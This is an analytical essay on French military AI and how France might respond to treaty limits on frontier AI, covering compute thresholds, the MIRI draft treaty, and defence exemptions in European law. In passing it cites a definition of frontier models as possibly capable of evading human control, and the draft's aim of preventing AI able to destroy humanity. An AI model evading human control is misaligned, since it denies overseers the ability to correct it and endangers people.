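# French defence AI and the prospect of France accepting limits on frontier AI

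## What limits on frontier AI would ask of France

Limits on frontier AI are rules, nearly all still proposals, by which states would cap, delay or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems. In France, they would affect defence as well as industry. The country has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a doctrine of strategic autonomy, which holds that it must be able to decide and fight without another state's permission. Its armed forces have been building up their own AI capability since 2024.

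The armed forces ministry runs its AI work through the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), which has existed since 1 May 2024. In September 2025 the ministry inaugurated Asgard, its classified AI supercomputer, at Mont-Valérien near Paris. The ministry buys models from Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains general-purpose AI. Mistral also works with Helsing, a German company that makes AI for armed forces.

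### Frontier models and how to measure them

The term "frontier model" ordinarily means a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level in the world at the time, so a model drops out of the category when newer ones overtake it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety and global security, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. This definition doesn't depend on how the model compares with others.

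France trails the leaders in frontier AI, but a rule with a fixed threshold could bind Mistral even if the company is some way behind them. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 explainer from an American think tank, lists Mistral Large 3 beside the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though this is weak evidence of how close Mistral is to them.

Rule-makers usually measure an AI model's scale by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. The EU's AI Act is the nearest legal reference point for France. Its *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission chose this threshold to capture the most advanced models and estimates that such a training run costs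 tens of millions. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Computation has a practical advantage over other yardsticks. Large training runs take a lot of planning, so a developer should know before training ends that it will cross the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, citing the Act's recitals. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP in the EU takes on extra duties but may continue training.

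### Four forms of limit

A restraint commitment is a state's promise not to build AI above an agreed level, or not to allow it on its territory, permanently or temporarily. Proposals for limits come in four forms, the last of which fits this definition only loosely.

The simplest limit is a ceiling on training computation. *Taking control* (2023) set out a tiered version, with free development below a "danger threshold", regulation above it, and a prohibition above a higher "moratorium threshold" that an international body would update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described how governments could enforce limits by controlling who gets the chips, through licences and export controls, or by regulating the hardware so that very large clusters run only with authorisation. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does, according to the review *International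 Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

A ceiling on training computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because models can reach the same capability with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. The treaty would therefore have to lower the ceiling over time or also restrict research into better algorithms. A state that signs would be accepting a limit that somebody else may later lower.

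The second form bans any system with capabilities above a set threshold, whatever it took to train. This is closer to what people worry about. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues, who would prefer to limit capabilities directly, fall back on limiting computation.

A timed pause stops development for a period. The best-known proposal is the 2023 open letter signed by Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, among others, which called for a six-month halt on frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. How burdensome a pause is depends almost entirely on how it ends. A six-month halt is a delay, but one that lasts until scientists agree the technology is safe might go on for decades.

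Another type of limit is a duty to test models before release. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes a request by a group of national leaders for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The Paris Call, the voluntary declaration that France and others signed on 9 November 2026, is mostly of this type, judging by the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

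Only the first three forms, a ceiling, a capability ban and a pause, would require France to forgo or delay models it could otherwise build. Testing takes money and time and may reveal some secrets, but the owner can still use the model afterward. If a failed test blocked a model for good, however, the duty to test would amount to a capability ban. A duty that applies at release might also not cover military models, since a ministry that keeps a model on its own classified machines does not release it in the ordinary sense.

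### One draft treaty in detail

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an example agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, that shows what a strict commitment would look like. MIRI is a research organisation that thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist and that their numbers are best guesses.

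The draft forbids parties to develop artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In practice the limits on computation do the work:

| Training computation | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
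| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that already exists | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so it would exceed MIRI's ceiling but not the EU's threshold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24 and twenty years to reach 10^25.

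The third row of the table matters more to France than it may seem to. A base model is the general model produced by the large first training run, and fine-tuning adapts it to a task with far less computation. Under the draft, a French laboratory could keep using models that existed before the treaty and could fine-tune them freely up to 10^22 FLOP, then under inspection up to 10^23, but it could not train a new large base model. Countries whose companies had already trained the best ones would keep them. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above the 10^24 line at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. A country that started late would be limited to the models it had, or could get, on the day the treaty took effect.

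The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be housed in a declared facility within 120 days, where inspectors or instruments would continuously monitor its use. The definition covers every supercomputer, including Asgard.

The limits themselves cover military projects. The ban applies to training by a state as well as by any company under its jurisdiction, and none of the fifteen articles exempts military or national-security AI. The draft's technical body may authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A combat model would fit poorly among these purposes, and either Washington or Beijing could veto it.

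Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres, and Article VII of the draft treaty lets more sensitive sites use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. They present this as a way to make the treaty more acceptable, but admit that it could backfire if other parties thought it unfair. This flexibility is also hard to reconcile with Article IV, which requires American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP and makes no exception for classified machines.

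A government committed to strategic autonomy may find the inspectors and the governance harder to accept than the ceiling. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council, each with a veto, and amendments would need only the council's consent. France could try to negotiate a seat. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to ship out its large chip clusters or make them inoperable.

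### Three answers, and some in between

France could refuse to sign, which would keep every option open on its own soil, but the consequences would depend on who else had signed. Under the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips to outsiders face a presumption of denial, and parties may respond to a dangerous project with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Refusal would have serious consequences if the two countries that dominate AI led the treaty. If the signatories were a group of middle powers with no control over the chip supply, France would face little beyond some diplomatic embarrassment.

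France could sign with a defence exemption, so that the limits applied to Mistral's civilian training but not to the ministry's. Such an exemption could mean freedom from the limits themselves or freedom from inspection. The MIRI draft offers a little freedom from inspection but none from the limits, so France would have to get a new clause added to exempt the ministry's training.

France could also accept the limits for both civilian and military projects. Under the MIRI draft, its armed forces could still run existing models, fine-tune them within the caps, and pursue research on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities. They would give up new large models built in France and the ability to decide alone when to resume building them.

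Governments often choose something between such answers. France could sign and then delay ratification, the step that makes a treaty binding. Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament before ratifying treaties that change statute law or commit state finances, which gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to wait. France could also follow the limits without joining, as Taiwan does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspections it accepts although it is not a party. Or it could agree to the mild early steps and stop there. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to their treaty in which countries other than the United States and China would begin by voluntarily disclosing how many data centres and large models they have, which France could do for years without giving anything up.

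### What stands in for a real offer

As of 10 November 2026, no government is publicly known to have asked France to make a binding commitment to limit frontier AI. The closest proposal is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September 2026 and which 22 political leaders endorsed. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that France, Britain, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the text does not explicitly propose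 a slowdown. France's absence is weak evidence of how it would respond to a ban, because the call did not ask countries to stop developing AI.

Any statement about what France would do is therefore an inference from evidence of uneven quality. Doctrine shows which principles the ministry defends in public, but officials write it in general terms and can interpret it broadly later. Contracts are better evidence of what the armed forces want, since they cost money, but the ministry signed them with no treaty in view, and they are weak evidence of what it would give up in one. Voluntary declarations are also weak evidence, because signing one commits France to almost nothing. The closest parallel may be how France has responded to binding law. EU law lets a member state depart from common rules, such as those on procurement, to protect an essential security interest, and a government's use of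 that exception gives some idea of what it would ask for in an AI treaty.

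## The case that France would refuse

French officials have talked so much about AI and military power that the case for refusal can rest almost entirely on their own words. It has four premises:

1. AI will decide future wars.
2. A country that has not mastered AI will depend on the countries that have.
3. Mastering AI means building it at the frontier.
4. France does not accept that sort of dependence where force is concerned.

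If all of these hold, France could not sign a restraint commitment that kept it below the frontier, however it was drafted. No French official appears to have made the argument in this form or applied it to a treaty. The claim about the frontier is the weakest, since the people who speak most confidently about sovereignty disagree over whether it requires being at the frontier.

### The comparison with the atom

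The most forceful official statement of the case is a speech that Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, gave on 8 March 2024 to the cadets of the École polytechnique, an engineering school with military status near Paris. In *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des armées* (Lecornu, 2024), he announced the creation of AMIAD, a defence AI agency whose mission was to let France master AI itself so that it would not depend on other powers. He told the cadets that AI would revolutionise how countries wage war or, more importantly, avoid it, as the atom had done. He compared AMIAD with the atomic energy commission that General de Gaulle founded in 1945 to begin, in Lecornu's account, the policy of nuclear deterrence. He thought France could become one of the three nations that nobody could ignore in AI.

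French governments have been less willing to share or trade away their nuclear force than anything else. France stayed out of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than thirty years after its first test. A minister who really saw AI in 2024 as comparable to the atom in 1945 would regard a ceiling on training as an attempt to close the group of AI powers before France could join. The MIRI draft would come close to doing that, because it bans new large models.

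But Lecornu was trying to recruit engineers, and French ministers often invoke de Gaulle in ceremonial speeches. The speech shows how the ministry likes to think of itself, but it is poor evidence of what the ministry would say in a negotiation.

Bertrand Rondepierre, who came from Google DeepMind to run AMIAD, has been more careful about the parallel with nuclear weapons. He told the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025 that nuclear weapons require a state to master a complex technology first, whereas anyone can run powerful algorithms on their own computer (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). He expected such software to be hard to control. If rules did come, he thought they would apply to the uses of AI, as he believed the EU's AI Act does for civilian systems (the Act also puts duties on the largest models,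 whatever their use). Speaking personally, he was not sure that more regulation was needed.

This weakens the comparison with the atom but gives a different reason to refuse. If AI spreads whatever governments do, a limit binds only the states that obey it. Rondepierre told the deputies that he assumes whatever people can imagine will happen, and that adversaries will not necessarily ask themselves the ethical questions France does. He doubted that controls on the technology itself would work, and a ceiling on computation is such a control. He also said that he had neither the role nor the competence to comment on the international issues. AMIAD advises the officials who negotiate but does not negotiate itself.

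Lecornu's evidence doesn't fully support his rhetoric that AI will decide wars. Drones in Ukraine fly through almost constant jamming, so they need some ability to reach a target without a pilot's signal, and commanders who can make sense of more data decide faster. Armies need AI for both, but it doesn't follow that the army with the largest model will win.

### Dependence, and where France already lives with it

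Rondepierre mostly explains sovereignty as a matter of skills. In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, a Ministère des Armées interview from before Asgard opened, he defined it as mastery of the technologies "through people who also know how to develop them". The ministry had contracted out such development for decades, and AMIAD is meant to bring part of it back in-house.

At the hearing he gave two reasons for doing so. The first is that some applications are so sensitive that the state must keep them in its own hands, and he gave AI for nuclear deterrence as an extreme example. The second is that the ministry relies on technologies that foreign private companies control, and Rondepierre wants it to be able to act alone if, for instance, AI models stopped being available as open source.

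Leaders outside the ministry now share this worry. On 30 November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called access to the most advanced models "a question of geopolitical power", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. If Europe relied on foreign AI, she said, others would decide what it got. On 2 December she said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

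The insurance argument is the strongest reason to expect France to refuse. A state barred from training large models has nothing to fall back on if a supplier cuts it off, and the supplier knows it. But a treaty would bind the other parties too, which changes what France needs insurance against. Under the MIRI draft, French forces could keep running every model they already held, and no other party could lawfully train a better one. The danger would come from states outside the treaty and from parties that cheat. The argument is therefore fairly weak if the United States and China both join and inspectors can check their compliance, but close to decisive if the only signatories are a handful of middle powers.

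France also rejects dependence less firmly than the doctrine suggests. Édouard Bénard, a left-wing deputy, asked Rondepierre how the country could claim technological sovereignty while relying so heavily on Asian semiconductors. Rondepierre told another deputy that Nvidia has a near-monopoly on the processors AI needs and that the ministry has to buy them. President Emmanuel Macron conceded on 3 December 2026 that it is very difficult to advance without Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). His answer was to secure long-term contracts and persuade the chip companies to set up in France.

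A defender of refusal could reply that a chip keeps working after its seller turns hostile, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to a model on its servers overnight. The distinction is fair, but it applies less to an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can store and run. In practice, French governments seem to accept dependence and try to manage it when they have no alternative. They might treat a frontier model the same way if the alternative cost enough.

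### What AMIAD is a commitment to

A decree of 23 April 2024 created AMIAD, less than two months after Lecornu's speech. The agency answers directly to the minister. Rondepierre told the committee that it works on three kinds of AI: administrative AI, where the ministry's needs resemble those of any large organisation; AI for analysing intelligence and planning operations; and AI inside real-time systems such as missiles and aircraft. AMIAD builds some products itself, commissions others, and develops some jointly with companies because the ministry's data cannot circulate freely.

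AMIAD does most of its development at Bruz, near Rennes, beside an existing technical centre of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's procurement arm. A smaller research group works on the Polytechnique campus at Palaiseau and publishes scientific papers. About fifty specialists already in the ministry moved to AMIAD from September 2024, and by 1 January 2025 it had 105 staff, with a target of 300 by 2026. Lecornu had promised 300 engineers and doctoral students, but in his interview Rondepierre gave 300 as the size of the whole agency, with three-quarters in technical jobs. He wanted about thirty to be serving military personnel, who would spend two or three years there and then take what they had learned back to the forces.

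The amount of money is less clear. The committee's chairman, Jean-Michel Jacques, spoke of more than €2 billion for defence AI by 2030, while Rondepierre spoke of €1.8 billion. The 2025 budget gave defence AI €300 million, about the yearly average if €2 billion were spread evenly over 2024 to 2030. AMIAD does not control most of the projects this money pays for. Rondepierre said that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all the funding to the agency, and that many programmes stayed with the DGA. One of them was the planned combat drone, for which the 2025 budget bill authorised commitments of €700 million. When the deputy Frank Giletti asked how much of that would go to AI, Rondepierre gave no figure.

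These are serious resources for a new agency, which hired fifty to sixty experts in its first few months. But they show a commitment to using AI, and the case that France would refuse limits depends on a commitment to building it at the frontier. Rondepierre described the mission in his interview as professionalising the use of AI in the armed forces and speeding up its integration. He told the committee that France does not operate on the same order of magnitude as the United States or China, but that his means were sufficient. Another deputy, Bernard Chaix, had put the annual spending of the American technology giants at $200 billion. A budget of €2 billion over seven years would not be enough to match them, so Rondepierre's view that his means were sufficient suggests that he had not been told to try.

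Rondepierre has also said that it "is not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves". He sees sovereignty as a matter of degree and wants to begin by mastering existing technologies, so that the ministry could do the work itself if it lost access to them. He told the deputies that even retraining one large language model for defence would take the ministry's entire computer to finish in a more or less reasonable time.

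One argument for linking AMIAD to frontier AI is that adopting AI may lead to building frontier models, since the same engineers and machines serve both. France founded its atomic energy commission in 1945 and tested its first bomb fifteen years later. AI could follow the same path, but AMIAD would then be evidence about a decision that French governments have yet to take.

The other argument concerns Mistral and is more persuasive. Rondepierre said that he did not want to turn the company into a defence contractor, because too much specialisation would divert it from its main business. The ministry therefore leaves the most expensive part of AI to civilian companies and adapts the results. A limit on Mistral's civilian training would cut off the ministry's French source of newer models, even if the ministry's own machines were exempt. On this reading, France would have a military reason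 to oppose limits on a civilian company, though officials have not made this argument explicitly.

### Macron's frontier model

Macron has gone further than the director of AMIAD. According to Kommersant's *Макрон*, a short Russian summary of his December 2026 interview with Politico, he said that Europe needs a frontier model of its own and that depending only on American models, or only on American and Chinese ones, would be unacceptable. He also proposed independent international testing of new models, so he does not object to every rule. But a low ceiling might leave Europe without a model of its own, which he ruled out.

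Macron demanded a European model, whereas Lecornu's speech was about France. A model owned jointly by France, Germany and the Netherlands would not obviously satisfy strategic autonomy in its strict form. Either Macron thinks a European model is independent enough for military use, or he wasn't thinking mainly about military use.

His other statements that week suggest the second. On 2 December he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought European leaders and eight companies to the Élysée: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The summit produced a joint text, Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), which is separate from the Paris Call on AI safety of 9 November. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* and ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico*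 (2026) give the five projects it lists:

| Project | Purpose | Defence use reported |
|---|---|---|
| Large European cloud and computing provider | Computing to train frontier models and to run AI in industry, government and research | None |
| Company to design advanced chips | Processors for cars, aircraft, robots and similar machines | Yes, defence systems are among the uses |
| Industrial AI agents | Software that carries out and checks tasks in design, production and operation | None |
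| Spatial intelligence network | Sensors and telecoms to watch airspace and infrastructure | Yes, a better European defence posture |
| AI for aircraft | Faster design, certification and production of the next generation | None |

The reports describe defence as a benefit of the chips and the sensors, but not of the computing provider, the one project that would help Europe train frontier models. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, are to develop the computing capacity. Macron said that the timetables and budgets were not yet settled, according to УНН's *Європа більше не хоче залежати від США та Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report.

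### EFAI

The more concrete announcement that day was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research project of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland with the Commission's support. The full title of the Élysée's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a step for European research in sovereign AI. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will pool public computing and own a non-profit laboratory, which will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the machines.

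The Élysée values the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of that is cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year for five years.

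That much time is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. If EFAI's processors were as fast as Nvidia's H100 chips, a year of its computing time would come to more than 3×10^26 FLOP, over thirty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and over three hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Processors run well below full speed in real training, nobody has said which machines the states would offer, and the laboratory will divide the hours among many teams. Even so, one big project could exceed both figures. In December 2026 France was helping to set up a laboratory whose largest possible experiments a strict treaty would ban.

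Accounts of EFAI's launch do not mention defence. The planned subjects are models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, according to Libnanews and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. A model that predicts how an action will change a scene could help a drone, so the armed forces might well use the results. But the founders say they want open science, which would be unusual for a weapons programme. The laboratory should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027, once it has a director and legal form.

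### Would industrial policy refuse anyway?

Macron's most frequent argument for technological independence does not rest on military needs. On 1 December he published a long post, reproduced in Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), on why Europe must secure that independence. He wrote about talent, start-ups, savings and the 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity that France has reserved for planned data centres, and said that Europeans did not want to be mere consumers of other people's innovations. He did not mention defence. Two days later the economy minister, Roland Lescure, said that Europe needed "une IA de frontière" to stay in the front rank, as Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté* reported. His case concerned markets, venture capital and public purchasing.

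The investment figures support the same conclusion. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, according to LeMagIT's *Sommet sur l’IA : la France et l’Union européenne répliquent (à) « Stargate »*. That is more than fifty times what the ministry plans to spend on defence AI by 2030. The comparison is rough, because the €109 billion consists of pledges, much of it from foreign investors and much of it for data centres that may never open. Mistral's revenue is a closer comparison. The company expects at least €1 billion in 2026, according to УНН. The whole 2025 defence AI budget would be less than a third of that, and the ministry spends it on many things besides Mistral. Defence is a useful customer for Mistral but cannot pay for frontier training.

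Even if France had no armed forces, the presidency and the economy ministry would therefore resist a ceiling that stopped Mistral. This makes refusal more likely but weakens the claim that defence would be the reason for it.

Industrial ambition does not always lead to refusal, however. Finland signed the industrial call and is a founder of EFAI, and its president, Alexander Stubb, had launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ten weeks earlier. Supporting a non-binding call is much easier than accepting a ban, but the Finnish government evidently sees no contradiction between wanting more European AI and wanting the most capable models under control. Stubb also doubts that the frontier is the right goal. He said in Paris that the next frontier would not necessarily be about the leading models and would depend on how industry applies AI, according to RTVE's *Europa reivindica su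 papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, made much the same point in The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe's AI lag*.

A country that is behind may even gain from a limit that holds back the leaders. RTVE, citing Stanford University's annual report, says 59 advanced models were developed in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and two in Europe. A ceiling set well above Mistral's next few models and below the next American ones would restrict French industry very little. Industrial policy should make France refuse a low ceiling that fixes the present ranking, such as the one in the MIRI draft.

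Defence changes the nature of a French refusal more than its likelihood. Other governments can compensate a country for industrial losses with money, market access or a guaranteed supply of foreign models, but they cannot easily compensate France for a loss of strategic autonomy, because French doctrine is not to rely on guarantees from other states. Defence also raises objections that an economy minister would hardly notice, such as those to inspectors at a classified site and to a council on which only Washington and Beijing have vetoes. If these objections matter most to the armed forces, changing the relevant clauses might win their support, whereas raising the ceiling would not.

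Conversely, if France had AMIAD but no ambition to build an AI industry, the ministry's stated programme could probably survive quite strict limits. Rondepierre's first aim is to master existing technologies, which even the MIRI draft would largely allow. He would lose the fallback of training a new model alone. How much that matters depends on what the forces use AI for, and may differ between a drone and a command system.

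### Who would be doing the refusing

Most of this evidence comes from a president who cannot stand again in the election due in spring 2027, around the time that EFAI should start work. His successor would almost certainly have to decide on any binding treaty. The January 2025 hearing gives some idea of whether his attitude would outlast him. Giletti and his colleague Gisèle Lelouis, both of the far-right Rassemblement national, argued for technological independence in defence. Chaix, whose party is allied with theirs, said that France must enter the race or risk being unable to defend its most vital interests. Deputies on the left asked about autonomous weapons, ethics and energy use, but none of them suggested that France should hold back from developing AI. Geneviève Darrieussecq, a centrist, wondered whether international rules were possible at all when states respect so few of the existing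 ones.

Members of a defence committee are a friendly audience for a defence agency, and nobody asked them to choose between AMIAD and a treaty. But deputies like these would vote on any treaty that needed parliament's approval under Article 53.

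## The case that France would sign with a defence exemption

An agreement that exempted the armed forces would answer several French objections to signing. No foreign inspector would enter Asgard, and neither Washington nor Beijing could veto a French military project. Two binding European texts, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, already leave out national defence. There is fairly strong evidence that French officials would ask for the same exemption again, but it is much less clear whether other states would grant it in a treaty on frontier AI.

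### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes, so French forces could rely on a model running abroad.

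The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a company writing software for a missile is exempt from the Act, just as the ministry's own engineers are. This matters because the ministry buys much of its AI.

The word "exclusively" is difficult because much of what the ministry buys began as a civilian product. *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the EU AI Act's articles, addresses such dual-use systems. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act, and its provider must comply. The Act also applies to any use of a military system for policing or humanitarian work. But the armed forces' own use of a civilian system stays outside the Act, whether or not they modify it.

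Paragraph 3 also excludes AI "systems" without mentioning models, whereas the duties above 10^25 FLOP apply to general-purpose models. The same article mentions models where it exempts scientific research, so the omission may be deliberate. A Mistral model above the threshold therefore seems to remain subject to the Act when the company sells it to civilians, even if the ministry is also a customer. The duties would probably not cover a model the ministry trained for itself, because they apply to models a provider places on the market.

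### France's part in widening it

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes. France wanted the exclusion to cover every authority acting for national security as well. The main account, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), is based on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight governments, among them Italy, Sweden and Finland, later supported the French position.

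The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, settled its position the same day. According to Agence Europe, it exempted military, defence and national security uses because some member states wanted this. A source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and her colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

The quoted minutes are the most direct evidence of how French diplomats negotiate on AI and defence, but they mostly concern police and border surveillance. In November 2023, for instance, France asked to keep the option of searching for people by a religious or political badge in cases of violent extremism or terrorist risk. The minutes do not cover training large models for the armed forces. France made its demands about large models separately, on behalf of industry, when it joined Germany and Italy in calling for lighter rules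 on foundation models such as GPT-4. A treaty on frontier AI would involve both subjects, and a defence exemption would not meet the demands France made for industry.

The exclusion may also be less secure than it looks. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that extending it to private companies contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 ruling on a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, the court confined the national security exception to what the state does by itself, without private actors. The court reads all such exceptions strictly. French negotiators therefore have some reason to want a treaty clause that explicitly covers contractors.

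### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened an AI convention for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention treats national security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

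That sentence is a fairly weak precedent because it follows an existing Council of Europe rule. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the language from the organisation's Statute, which has always kept defence out of its work. The EU also took part through the Commission, so the clause can't show what France itself demanded.

The national security clause was more of a choice, and Vogiatzoglou sees in it the same push by governments as in the AI Act. The drafters limited the clause so that the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent they are intended for purposes unrelated to national security, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

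### Article 346

EU law has a more general exception, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets a member state withhold information if the state considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The state may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material, provided that the measures don't distort competition in goods with no specifically military purpose. EU legislators often restate the exception when they regulate something close to defence, as in a recent law on firearms (Council of the EU, 2024).

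Governments use such exceptions heavily when they buy equipment. A 2009 directive was meant to increase competition in defence purchasing, but according to the French think tank IRIS (2026), governments, companies and the Commission have only partly applied or enforced it. The share of defence contracts advertised in the EU's official database rose from about 8.5% in 2011–2015 to an average of 11.7% in 2016–2018. In June 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, estimated that governments still awarded about 80% of defence purchases directly.

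Article 346 allows a state to depart only from EU rules, so it would not excuse France from a separate treaty with the United States and China. But its right to withhold information resembles an exemption from inspection, and its right to take measures over arms resembles an exemption from the limits themselves. A French lawyer drafting a defence exemption would therefore have a familiar model.

### The decision of 19 June 2026

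On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new building for AMIAD at Bruz and declared defence AI an essential security interest. In its press release, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026), the ministry cited urgency, arguing that France must be ready for a possible high-intensity war by 2030 and that ordinary public purchasing struggles to combine speed, access to leading technology and suppliers it can trust. The new status activates "exceptional" purchasing mechanisms that EU law provides for.

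The press release mentions neither Article 346 nor any particular procedure, though "essential security interest" is the treaty's own wording. The exception usually lets a ministry negotiate with a supplier it has chosen, without an open European tender. Vautrin said that waits of months could be cut to weeks when necessary, and that promising start-ups could come in faster. AMIAD is responsible for putting this into practice. Erkul Dayanç (2026) reported in *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* that the ministry also promised tighter security requirements and state oversight throughout a system's life. According to ECO's *França acelera adoção de IA na defesa por razões de segurança nacional* (2026), the decision followed an announcement by Lecornu, by then prime minister, that France had replaced the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision.

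Vautrin said the decision raised AI to the same level as deterrence, intelligence or cryptography. France accepts very little outside scrutiny in these fields, and a government that meant the comparison literally would not let foreign inspectors near its military AI. Macron has since made a similar comparison. On 14 October he devoted a whole defence council (the meeting in which the president and senior ministers settle defence policy) to AI, and ranked it with nuclear weapons and space (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*).

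Legally, though, the June decision is about buying. It doesn't secure an exemption for France in any international negotiation, and other states have no reason to treat it as if it did. It is useful as political evidence. Vautrin called it "political and strategic", and a ministry that has just claimed special treatment for AI under European rules would probably claim it again under a stricter treaty.

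### What the ministry counts as defence AI

The press release defines defence AI as AI integrated into systems that permit the use or suppression of force. The ministry does not explain "suppression", which could refer to air defence or jamming. The definition is much narrower than AMIAD's work, which also covers office software and intelligence analysis. It may be narrow because Article 346's clause on arms covers only products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958.

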